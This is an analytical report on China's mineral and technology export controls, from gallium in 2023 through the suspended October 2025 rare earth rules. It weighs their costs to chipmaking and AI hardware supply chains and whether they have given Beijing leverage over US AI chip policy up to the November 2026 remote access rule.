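# Assessments of China's export controls as leverage in the AI chip contest

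## How China's mineral and technology controls work, and how they grew

Since July 2023, China has restricted exports of a growing list of minerals, magnets and technologies that other countries buy mostly from Chinese suppliers, largely in response to US rules that limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Research institutes in Washington and elsewhere, and scholars in China, have studied whether these restrictions give China leverage, meaning the ability to make the US government change its policy by causing harm or credibly threatening to. The answer depends partly on the legal form of the restrictions, most of which are licence requirements and only a few of which are bans, and partly on which US action prompted each measure.

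The US controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-end chips and the equipment for making them. Cory Combs (2025) reports in *Security Holism*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, that Japan and the Netherlands moved to curb their own exports of chipmaking equipment in the first half of 2023, and that Washington widened its rules that October and again in December 2024. The newest rule, which the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued in November 2026 (BIS, 2026), is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting remote access to American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*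 (2026).

China could not respond with similar controls, because American AI companies do not depend on Chinese chips or chipmaking machines. But they do rely on Chinese metals, often through several layers of suppliers. Rare earths, for example, are seventeen metallic elements used in magnets, coatings and electronics. China accounts for roughly 70 percent of rare earth mining, 90 percent of processing and 93 percent of magnet manufacturing, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

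### The licence

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020 and gave the country its first consolidated legal basis for export controls, which had previously been spread across the Customs Law, the Foreign Trade Law and various regulations. Regulations released in October 2024 merged the existing controls into one list of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and made it quicker to add new items. Combs, who heads supply chain research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks only a moderately sized subset of the controls can reasonably be described as dual-use.

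The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the system. Exporters of listed items must obtain a licence before the goods leave the country, and must tell the ministry who will use them and for what. The regulations set 45 days for the licensing process, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, attach conditions or leave the application pending. MOFCOM also keeps a Control List of companies that may not receive listed goods, many of them American defence contractors, and a separate watch list of doubtful end users.

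A licence requirement is probably more useful for bargaining than a ban, though it is milder on paper. A ban applies to every buyer and gives them all a reason to look for another supplier. Under licensing, the ministry can approve civilian orders while refusing military ones, or slow approvals during a dispute and speed them up afterwards, without publishing anything. CSIS reports that after the tariff truce of May 2025, China delayed licences for rare earths without formally abandoning the deal, and some US manufacturers began to shut down production.

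Licensing can also give Beijing commercial information. When MOFCOM announced its broadest rules in October 2025, Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS warned that applicants might have to hand over customer details and technical specifications. Kim Daegwon, a South Korean customs broker, expected officials to ask for the bill of materials, which records a manufacturer's supplier and price for each input. Both made these predictions in The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. If they were right, the ministry could learn from enough applications where in a foreign supply chain a refusal would do the most damage.

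### From gallium to the October 2025 package

MOFCOM imposed its first mineral controls of this kind on 3 July 2023, requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The Netherlands had moved to restrict key chipmaking equipment three days earlier. MOFCOM added graphite, which is used in batteries and chip production, on 20 October, three days after Washington extended its chip rules to Nvidia processors such as the H800.

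In December 2023 the government used a different statute, the Foreign Trade Law, to control know-how. A catalogue under that law banned the export of techniques for separating rare earths and for making samarium-cobalt and neodymium-iron-boron magnets, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. Combs attributes the ban to a desire to protect domestic industry. It also affects leverage, because foreign competitors who cannot buy the techniques will take longer to replace Chinese products. In September 2024 the government began requiring export licences for antimony, which munitions makers need. Combs interprets this as a warning at a time of rising tension.

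Announcement No. 46 of 3 December 2024, issued one day after the third round of US chip controls, was harsher and named the United States. It bans sales of any dual-use item to US military users or for military purposes. It also refuses licences "in principle" for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) bound for the United States, and requires stricter checks on graphite. MOFCOM also warned that it could take legal action against organisations and individuals in any country who broke the rules. Combs notes that this was the first time it had explicitly invoked that authority.

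The next two rounds responded to tariffs, not to a new chip rule, which matters when judging analysts' claims that the mineral controls moved chip policy. On 4 February 2025, three days after President Trump added a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, MOFCOM began requiring export licenses for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. On 4 April, two days after Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, it added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Both sets of controls apply to every destination. The April rules cover magnets containing dysprosium or terbium but not downstream products such as motors, speakers and headphones, according to guidance reported in SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025). South Korean press reports cited by Geopolitechs say the Chinese government also wrote to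 Korean manufacturers telling them to stop selling US military contractors equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths.

In autumn 2025, the dispute over chips again triggered new Chinese controls. On 29 September BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended US export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its lists. On 9 October MOFCOM published seven measures. Four added goods to the dual-use list: superhard materials, rare earth ores and processing equipment, five more rare earths (bringing the total to 12 of the 17), and lithium batteries with their graphite anode materials. Announcement No. 62 covered rare earth technology and defined "export" broadly enough to include consulting, joint research and employment. It also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign mines, refineries or magnet plants without permission. Another measure blacklisted 14 foreign organisations,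 including TechInsights, the Canadian firm whose teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Announcement No. 61

The remaining notice drew most of the attention, because in it MOFCOM claimed authority over trade that involves no Chinese company. Its legal basis is Article 49 of the 2024 regulations, which lets MOFCOM require licences from foreigners who pass on Chinese dual-use goods, goods that contain them, or goods made with Chinese technology. MOFCOM had not issued detailed rules under that article before.

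Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full text into English as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Part 1 of an appendix lists 13 materials: seven rare earth metals, four alloys and two oxides. Part 2 lists certain magnets, the "parts, components, and modules" that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are slabs of material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. A foreign company needs a MOFCOM licence to ship a Part 2 product from one foreign country to another if Chinese materials from Part 1 make up 0.1 percent or more of its value.

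A separate provision, which has no value threshold, covers listed items made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology. CSET's wording suggests that such items must also contain Chinese rare earths to be covered. Two law firm papers, Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) and White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, treat use of the technology alone as enough, and Article 49 supports their reading.

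The text leaves it unclear whether the 0.1 percent test applies to a finished machine as a whole. Part 2 does not mention finished machines. The wider reading rests on a form that exporters must pass to their customers, which extends the test to any product that "can be used independently" and whose Chinese rare earth content exceeds 0.1 percent of its value. Under the wider reading, the maker of a $200 million chipmaking machine would need Beijing's permission to ship it from the Netherlands to South Korea once it contained $200,000 worth of listed Chinese rare earths.

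The rule counts the value of the metals, alloys and oxides, not of the finished magnets, so a machine could contain more than $200,000 worth of magnets and still fall below the threshold. The threshold falls with the price, so it is lower for a component. A $100,000 motor module shipped to the machine's maker would cross it with $100 of dysprosium and terbium. Even if toolmakers never needed a licence for the machine, their suppliers would need one for the parts.

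MOFCOM refuses applications in principle when the buyer is a foreign military, a company on its control or watch lists, or a subsidiary in which such a company holds at least 50 percent. It also refuses in principle when the goods would serve weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or "improving potential military capabilities". It reviews applications case by case when the rare earth items are for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, for the equipment and materials used to produce those chips, or for research on AI with potential military uses. Such AI research could plausibly fall under the refusal clause too, and the notice does not specify which clause takes precedence, so officials would decide.

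Most of these rules are modeled on American ones. US law has long claimed authority over foreign goods with enough American content. The threshold was 25 percent from 1987, and 10 percent in some cases, until the October 2022 chip rules cut it to zero for certain items going to China. China's claim over foreign goods made with its technology follows the US foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and was used against Huawei in 2020. China's 50 percent clause copies the US affiliates rule issued ten days earlier. Geopolitechs finds China's chip and AI categories almost identical to the core of the US controls.

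### The draft list of AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM proposed export controls on AI, a more recent Chinese strength. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, the draft already requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's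 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft's exemptions are so wide that it would withhold little from American AI companies. It looks more like the 2023 catalogue of magnet techniques, which protects China's technological lead, than like the gallium ban.

### Matching or escalation

Combs offers the clearest account of how Beijing chooses its targets. In his view, China aims to match the provocation both symbolically and materially. Licensing chip minerals in answer to chip controls was a symbolic match. In the 2025 tariff war, China matched the US rates exactly, but equal rates hurt China more because it sells far more to the United States than it buys, so it added the April rare earth controls to make up the difference. Minerals suit that purpose because restricting them does comparatively little harm to China at home. Combs gave this testimony in April 2025, but the October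 package also fits it well. Its 50 percent clause mirrors the American one, and its licensing claim over world trade in magnets inflicts material harm.

Combs also describes the controls as defensive, citing their timing as his main evidence. *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, by Philip Luck and Gray for CSIS, reaches a similar view from four cases between August 2020 and February 2025, and finds that China's replies often came within days of the American action. The dates support the finding about speed, but they are weaker evidence of cause, because Washington has acted so often that almost any Chinese measure will come within days of some US one. The gallium controls came three days after the Dutch move but nine months after the first US chip rules. Combs thinks MOFCOM probably prepared the later controls in advance and waited for an occasion to issue them. If so, the American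 action determined when the controls were issued, but perhaps not much of what they contained.

US officials called China's October 2025 package an escalation that came "out of the blue". Cui Fan, a Beijing trade law professor who sits on an expert group advising MOFCOM, disagrees in an essay that Geopolitechs translated as *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. He counts around 20 new US restrictions between the Madrid trade talks of mid-September and 9 October, and calls the Chinese rules a reciprocal response. He also considers them restrained. China controlled just over 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 for the United States. Its control list had 82 entities, while the US Entity List named over 1,100 from mainland China, so a 50 percent rule reaches many more companies when the United States applies it. The rare earth rules single out no country, and civilian buyers in the United States can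 apply for licences like buyers elsewhere.

Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that a truly equivalent US step would require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of any chip made with American technology. Cui replies that Americans would hardly be happier if China sorted countries by risk and refused the riskiest, as Washington does. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Doshi's point, which is about how much trade the rule covers. The number of items and listed companies is a poor measure of that when a few of the items go into magnets everywhere. Cui is persuasive about the rule's form, since nearly every clause has a US precedent, but Doshi has the stronger argument about its reach. The licence requirement would have applied to Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms whose governments played no part in the US affiliates rule. Cui also concedes that China had been preparing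 extraterritorial controls for years, and traces them to a 2019 Communist Party decision. The affiliates rule can explain the 50 percent clause and the timing, but hardly the whole design.

### In force and suspended, as of 5 December 2026

The most ambitious controls, the 0.1 percent rule and the technology rule, have never taken effect. MOFCOM had set them to start on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended all six of the October export control notices, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Only Announcement No. 62, on rare earth technology, and the provision of No. 61 on re-exports of Chinese-made items had taken effect by then, about four weeks earlier. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MOFCOM has also paused the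 second clause of Announcement No. 46, which bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to US buyers, until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

The April 2025 licence requirements for the seven rare earths still apply to all destinations, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets depend on. The ban on dual-use sales to the US military also remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Neither suspension affects the older licence requirements for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, or the February 2025 requirements for tungsten and the other four metals.

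## What the controls have cost, and how far they reach AI hardware

The licence rules of 2023 and 2024 made several metals much more expensive outside China but stopped few factories. The rules of April 2025 halted some car production within about two months. Much of the difference comes from how widely manufacturers use each material and how much of it they had in stock or could buy elsewhere.

### Gallium and germanium

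The most widely quoted figure for gallium and germanium is a forecast from before the ban. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) report, Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) estimated that a complete stop to China's net exports of both metals would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. A stop to gallium exports alone would cost $3.1 billion, and a stop to germanium exports alone $0.4 billion. The central estimate for both metals is about 0.01 percent of US GDP. Roughly 40 percent of that loss would fall on makers of semiconductor devices, according to Metal Tech News (2024).

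The USGS modelled a halt in Chinese exports to every country, whereas the ban of December 2024 applied only to the United States. Yet prices rose more than the model predicted. The USGS expected a total halt to raise gallium prices by more than 150 percent and germanium prices by 26 percent, as Mining.com reported in *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. *China’s mineral export restrictions*, a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (Wachtmeister, 2025), found that increases in Europe peaked at 365 percent for gallium and 400 percent for germanium. The controls may not explain all of the germanium increase, since much of it came a year after they began, when prices were also rising inside China. Still, the gap suggests that the USGS estimate is shaky, and possibly too low.

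Wachtmeister used Chinese customs data to compare average monthly exports before and after each control, leaving out the first three to six months, when volumes swung widely. For gallium, he compared January 2022 to June 2023 with January 2024 to October 2025. The rare earth figures cover only a few months after the controls. The price column compares the highest European spot price after each control with the price before it.

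| Product | Change in China's exports to all countries | Peak rise in European price |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium, processed | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | 437% |
| Natural graphite | +2% | 15% |
| Rare earth magnets | +25% | no figure |
| Dysprosium oxide | −29% | 289% |
| Yttrium oxide | −50% | no figure |

China's direct sales of gallium and germanium to the United States stopped in August 2023, when licensing began, sixteen months before the formal ban. The ban therefore changed little in direct trade, but it also prohibited resale through other countries, which is how American buyers had been getting their supply.

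CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes that route. After 2023, US firms appeared to diversify their gallium supply by buying from Japan, Germany and other partners, but foreign refiners depend on China, which produces 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. Japan's refiners get about 60 percent of their input from Chinese raw metal and the rest from recycled scrap. Under the December 2024 rule, a refiner that sold to an American customer risked losing its main supplier.

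CSIS warned in 2025 that shortages might soon reach production lines as firms ran down their stocks. It also cited the USGS study for a loss of $8 billion from a full gallium embargo, but that figure is near the top of the study's range for gallium and more than twice its central estimate. Most of CSIS's own evidence is prices and reports that Korean firms had waited months for licences. It names only one disruption of deliveries, which involved antimony. The German adhesives maker Henkel declared force majeure, citing events beyond its control to excuse missed deliveries.

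High prices did little damage partly because the sums involved are small. The United States officially uses about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, though CSIS estimates up to 200 tonnes, counting the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. At the May 2025 price of $687 per kilogram, 20 tonnes cost less than $14 million. Chip firms can easily pay that, so a shortage would hurt them only if they could not get any gallium. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, before it was clear whether that would happen.

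### The magnet shortage of spring 2025

The April 2025 rules affected buyers in every country. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets that May, 74 percent less than a year earlier, according to customs data published by SMM (2025). GDN Online reports that this was the lowest monthly total since February 2020. Shipments to the United States fell to 46 tonnes, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025).

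Customs delays added to the effect of refused licences. Magnets outside the rules share a customs code with controlled ones, and according to SMM, customs officers held shipments while they checked which kind they contained. Licensing can therefore hurt buyers of goods that MOFCOM never listed.

Cars contain dozens of small motors with such magnets, and carmakers keep little stock, so one missing part can stop an assembly line. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* reports that Suzuki suspended production of its Swift model. Several European car parts plants stopped work in early June, and European semiconductor firms warned they were weeks away from doing the same, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinas rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025).

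Magnet exports recovered quickly once the two governments reached a truce. The United States received 619 tonnes in July. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson 2026), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, finds that China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, and that shipments to the United States were back at their 2024 average by July. But CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that US imports never returned to 2024 levels. The two findings are probably compatible, because US volumes have varied widely from month to month. In November 2025 they fell 11 percent from a year earlier, while shipments to Europe rose 60 percent. *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026), from the Washington policy group Silverado, reports that as of July 2026, shipments to the United States for the year were still below 2024 levels. Columbia University's Center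 on Global Energy Policy points out that these figures count only loose magnets, not those inside imported motors and other finished goods.

Exports of raw rare earths did not recover in the same way. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium in the eight months before the controls and 17 tonnes between April and December 2025, a fall of about 95 percent. CSIS counts another 20 tonnes in February 2026, compared with more than 66 tonnes in January 2025. Shipments rose in March, but Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) shows them back at zero in May. By the autumn China had sent a significant quantity of yttrium oxide, though Silverado (2026) still puts total yttrium shipments well below historical levels.

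Sanderson sees this pattern as a strategy to keep control of the materials that foreign magnet makers need while continuing to sell China's own finished magnets. Another explanation he offers is that China itself was short of heavy rare earths. It imports many of them from Myanmar, where rebels seized important mines in October 2024. In March 2025, a month before the controls, those shipments were 89 percent lower than a year earlier. Scarcity may well have contributed, but it can't easily explain how exports were divided among countries. In May 2026 China's total dysprosium exports were within their normal range, but most went to South Korea and almost none to Japan.

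### Japan in 2026

China's restrictions on Japan are an example of controls aimed at a single country. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. The dispute was over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's statement in November that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, not over chip controls. Bloomberg estimated that the ban could affect up to 40 percent of China's exports to Japan. Hours after the ban, China also opened an anti-dumping investigation into an important chipmaking material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026).

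On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its Control List, including Japan's space agency and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, IHI and NEC. It put another 20 on its watch list, including Subaru and TDK, a large maker of magnets and electronic components. Firms on the watch list can still buy Chinese goods, although some accounts describe TDK as banned. Their suppliers must apply for each licence individually, as Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) explains, and MOFCOM exempts itself from the usual time limit for deciding. On 29 June MOFCOM added 20 more organisations to each list, mostly in defence, aerospace and maritime engineering, according to USITO's *MOFCOM Adds 40 Japanese Entities to Restricted entity list and Watch List* (2026).

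In the first two months of the controls, China's exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare earth shipments fell 78 percent, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Silverado (2026) found that Japan received no controlled rare earth compounds or metals in January and 7.1 tonnes in February, compared with a monthly average of more than 100 tonnes in the second half of 2025. Gallium shipments fell to zero in those two months, from 8,007 kilograms a year earlier, Jennings and Nurmamat report in *China cuts exports of 2 hi-tech metals to Japan*. The loss of gallium matters to the United States because it had turned to Japan for the metal after 2023.

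Magnet shipments to Japan continued in the early months but later fell too. They were down 52 percent in July and 17 percent in August from a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

China's exports of the seven controlled rare earths to Japan fell 51 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and those to the United States fell 28 percent, according to Nikkei calculations reported in The Standard's *Chinas rare earth exports to Japan plunge 51pc for first half*. The comparison understates the loss in both countries, because the controls had already cut trade for almost half of the earlier period. Japan's dysprosium imports from all sources fell 82 percent to 13 tonnes, and its yttrium imports fell 74 percent, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports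 plunge 82%* (2026).

China seems to have avoided shutting down Japanese industry. Nikkei's sources, as relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026), said that officials sometimes issued licences after learning that a car plant would otherwise stop. An economist at Mizuho Research estimated that halving rare earth supplies for six months would cut Japan's GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, according to StratNews Global. As a share of the economy, that is roughly ten times the USGS estimate for gallium and germanium, though the models differ. CSIS thinks the harm will reach the United States too if the restrictions last, because Japanese firms process Chinese metals for American defence, car and chip companies.

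### Which parts of an AI system depend on these materials

AI processors are silicon chips and contain very little of the restricted metals. AI hardware is exposed mainly through the machines that make the chips and the equipment around them in a data centre. There are few public figures on how much of each material this hardware needs, so any estimate of how soon a cutoff would matter is rough.

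Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, use magnetic motors to position each wafer precisely. Ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon, steer their beams with magnets, though many of these are electromagnets that need no rare earths. Permanent magnets last for years, so a factory that already has its machines needs few new ones. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in the ChinaTalk interview *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025) that many of these companies had built up stocks and that a halt in magnet sales would not bring the chip industry to a standstill. It might make new tools harder to build. A long cutoff would therefore delay new factories, but only after toolmakers had used up their stocks.

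Yttrium oxide coatings protect the chamber walls of etching machines, which carve circuits with plasma, a hot ionised gas that also eats away at the walls. The coatings wear out, so factories regularly replace the coated parts. Aluminium oxide can replace yttrium oxide but protects less well. A yttrium shortage could therefore affect working factories sooner than a magnet shortage. The collapse in US supplies after April 2025 partly tests this. The shortages that CSIS reports were in aerospace, where manufacturers use yttrium to protect engines from heat and had begun to ration it. Chip equipment probably needs much less, and its makers can afford to pay more. But Japan now receives very little yttrium too, which makes it harder to buy coated parts there.

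Chip factories use up sputtering targets, so a real shortage would affect existing production once stocks ran out. Miller considers the strength of China's position "really unclear" because nobody has tested it. The volumes are small, and chipmakers might find other suppliers or buy Chinese material without Beijing noticing.

Gallium compounds go into power converters and some of the lasers that send data between servers, and germanium goes into optical fibre. A shortage would probably delay new data centres more than it would reduce the output of AI processors. Silicon can replace gallium nitride in power converters, with some loss of efficiency. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers, but indium has also required a Chinese export licence since February 2025. United Nations University reports that the US defence stockpile held germanium but no gallium in 2023. Gallium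 is hard to stockpile because its shelf life is just one year, according to CSIS.

Many of the cables, resistors and capacitors in servers still come from China, Miller says, although the companies involved say they are looking for other suppliers. MOFCOM's mineral controls do not cover these parts directly, but they can still affect capacitors made elsewhere, because manufacturers add traces of dysprosium or yttrium to the ceramic. Several leading capacitor makers, including TDK, are Japanese. Losing Chinese parts could cause trouble quickly, but factories in other countries can make them. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said in the same interview that there are relatively few points in this supply chain where China could disrupt production for years.

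### Would chip production stop?

Miller's view is hard to reconcile with European semiconductor firms' warning in June 2025 that they were only weeks from stopping production. That warning is the best evidence that a cutoff could quickly hurt existing chip production. Still, the firms were describing a risk, and magnet exports recovered soon afterwards. European chipmakers also mostly produce chips for cars and industrial machines, not AI processors, so their problems are weak evidence about the factories that supply Nvidia.

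CSIS's gallium warning also concerns a different part of the industry. Its main examples are military radars, which use chips made of gallium nitride. A long embargo could stop production of those chips while AI processor factories kept running. For AI processors, Miller's judgement seems more likely to hold in the first months of a cutoff. It is less reassuring over a year or more, because stocks of targets and coated parts would run down and toolmakers would need new magnets.

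China would also find it hard to enforce a cutoff. McGuire's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Under Announcement No. 61, TSMC would in theory need a licence to use Chinese rare earths in its advanced chips. If it didn't apply, Beijing could ask to inspect its factories, but Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome the inspectors. Beijing could argue that TSMC must be using Chinese material because it was still producing chips, but TSMC might be drawing on a large stock. McGuire also doubts that China would punish TSMC by refusing its products, since China needs them.

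Export controls are harder to enforce when buyers need only small quantities. A carmaker needs a steady supply of magnets from large producers, and officials can track those producers' sales. But a chip factory may need so little of a controlled material that an intermediary could supply it without attracting attention.

MOFCOM can also threaten TSMC's suppliers, an option McGuire's example leaves out. Many of them depend on Chinese materials. CSIS expected such threats to work with gallium, because foreign refiners earn too little from American customers to risk losing their Chinese supply. The threats would probably work less well on TSMC's suppliers, since few would easily give up such an important customer.

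Miller expected the wider economy to suffer more than the chip industry, because carmakers and other manufacturers use far more magnets. He had already seen during the shortage of April and May 2025 how sensitive the White House was to trouble in the car industry.

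## Whether the controls have changed US chip policy

By May 2025 the magnet shortage had given China something to trade. Washington has since made two deals in which it lifted or suspended export controls while China eased its own. In November 2026 it tightened its chip rules despite the risk of Chinese retaliation. China's restrictions give it leverage over chip policy only if they lead the US government to give up something it would otherwise have kept. Several US concessions are therefore weak evidence of leverage, because Washington had imposed the measures only weeks earlier in order to trade them away.

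### The June 2025 deal

The tariff truce of May 2025 came under strain within days. In mid-May, the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Rare earth supplies from China fell sharply. CSIS reports that China stopped exports entirely after the guidance, but some magnets still left the country that month. Washington responded by telling companies by letter that they now needed licences to sell China chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

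In June China agreed to issue rare earth licences. In return the United States lifted its new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier US limits. CSIS thinks Washington also committed, at least implicitly, to issuing no new export controls on China. The United States kept its limits on more powerful chips and on chipmaking equipment.

Most of these concessions are weak evidence of leverage over chip policy. CSIS describes the US controls imposed that spring as bargaining chips, and ethane has no clear connection to national security. Lifting those controls only restored the earlier policy. The pressure also worked in both directions, since China had to release rare earths to get the design software it wanted.

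The H20 is the more important case, but China's mineral controls may not have been decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), says Trump himself "believes in tech exports to China". Washington has since licensed exports of the H200, a stronger chip that CSIS does not list among the terms of either deal. Trump may well have wanted the H20 sales anyway, in which case the rare earth licences gave him a concession to point to in return. The magnet shortage caused the pressure from carmakers, so that pressure is not really a rival explanation.

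### The October 2025 truce

In October China mostly threatened future restrictions. Under the truce, China suspended its new rules, including Announcement No. 61, for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. Both sides returned roughly to their mid-September positions. China kept its April licence requirements, and the United States kept its chip and equipment controls and the Entity List itself.

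Beijing had asked for far more. Vice Premier He Lifeng reportedly demanded the full removal of US export controls and tariffs at the Madrid talks in September, according to *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

The suspension of the affiliates rule is the best evidence that China's mineral controls have changed US policy, because US officials had not written the rule as a bargaining chip. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Schneider and Ottinger that it was "normal regulatory maintenance". The rule stopped companies on the Entity List from buying American technology through unlisted subsidiaries. One assessment cited by IFP found that it raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from 1,400 to 20,000. The US suspended it for at least a year in exchange for China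 suspending rules that had mostly not taken effect.

The truce also included tariff relief, so both governments had other reasons to settle. But tariffs better explain why they wanted a deal than why Washington made this concession. It could have offered only lower tariffs, as IFP recommended nine days before the leaders met.

CSIS reports that after the truce the US government effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China, because the controls had become part of the negotiations. This pause may have been the larger concession. If CSIS is right, dependence on Chinese minerals restrained US policy even when China was not withholding anything new.

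It is difficult to prove that the controls have changed US chip policy, and there are other explanations for some of the delay in US restrictions. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS could have restricted this through the conditions on its chip export licences. Carnegie thinks BIS held back because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

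Corporate lobbying may explain why the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, summarises reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It then delayed blacklisting the company for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted the department to act.

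The pause was also incomplete. In June 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close what it called "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry. MOFCOM immediately responded with a verbal protest, reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world and covers Chinese customers as well as those based in Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among linked data centres,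 because BIS adds their capacity together.

A second provision requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. The rule also tightens checks on foundries that make advanced chips for outside designers, and threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

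The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reports. The rule targets both sources, so it could affect up to about two-fifths of that computing power. The loss will probably be smaller, because BIS can grant licences and Chinese firms can still rent amounts below the threshold. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 sales, would double the US lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve.

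The threat of mineral controls did not prevent this rule, which Rhodium calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. Domestic politics seem to have outweighed the threat. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Both events strengthened officials and legislators who wanted tighter controls. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the usual process had not been moving towards such a rule.

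### Why Beijing held back

On 17 November MOFCOM threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). A week later MOFCOM nevertheless extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to US buyers.

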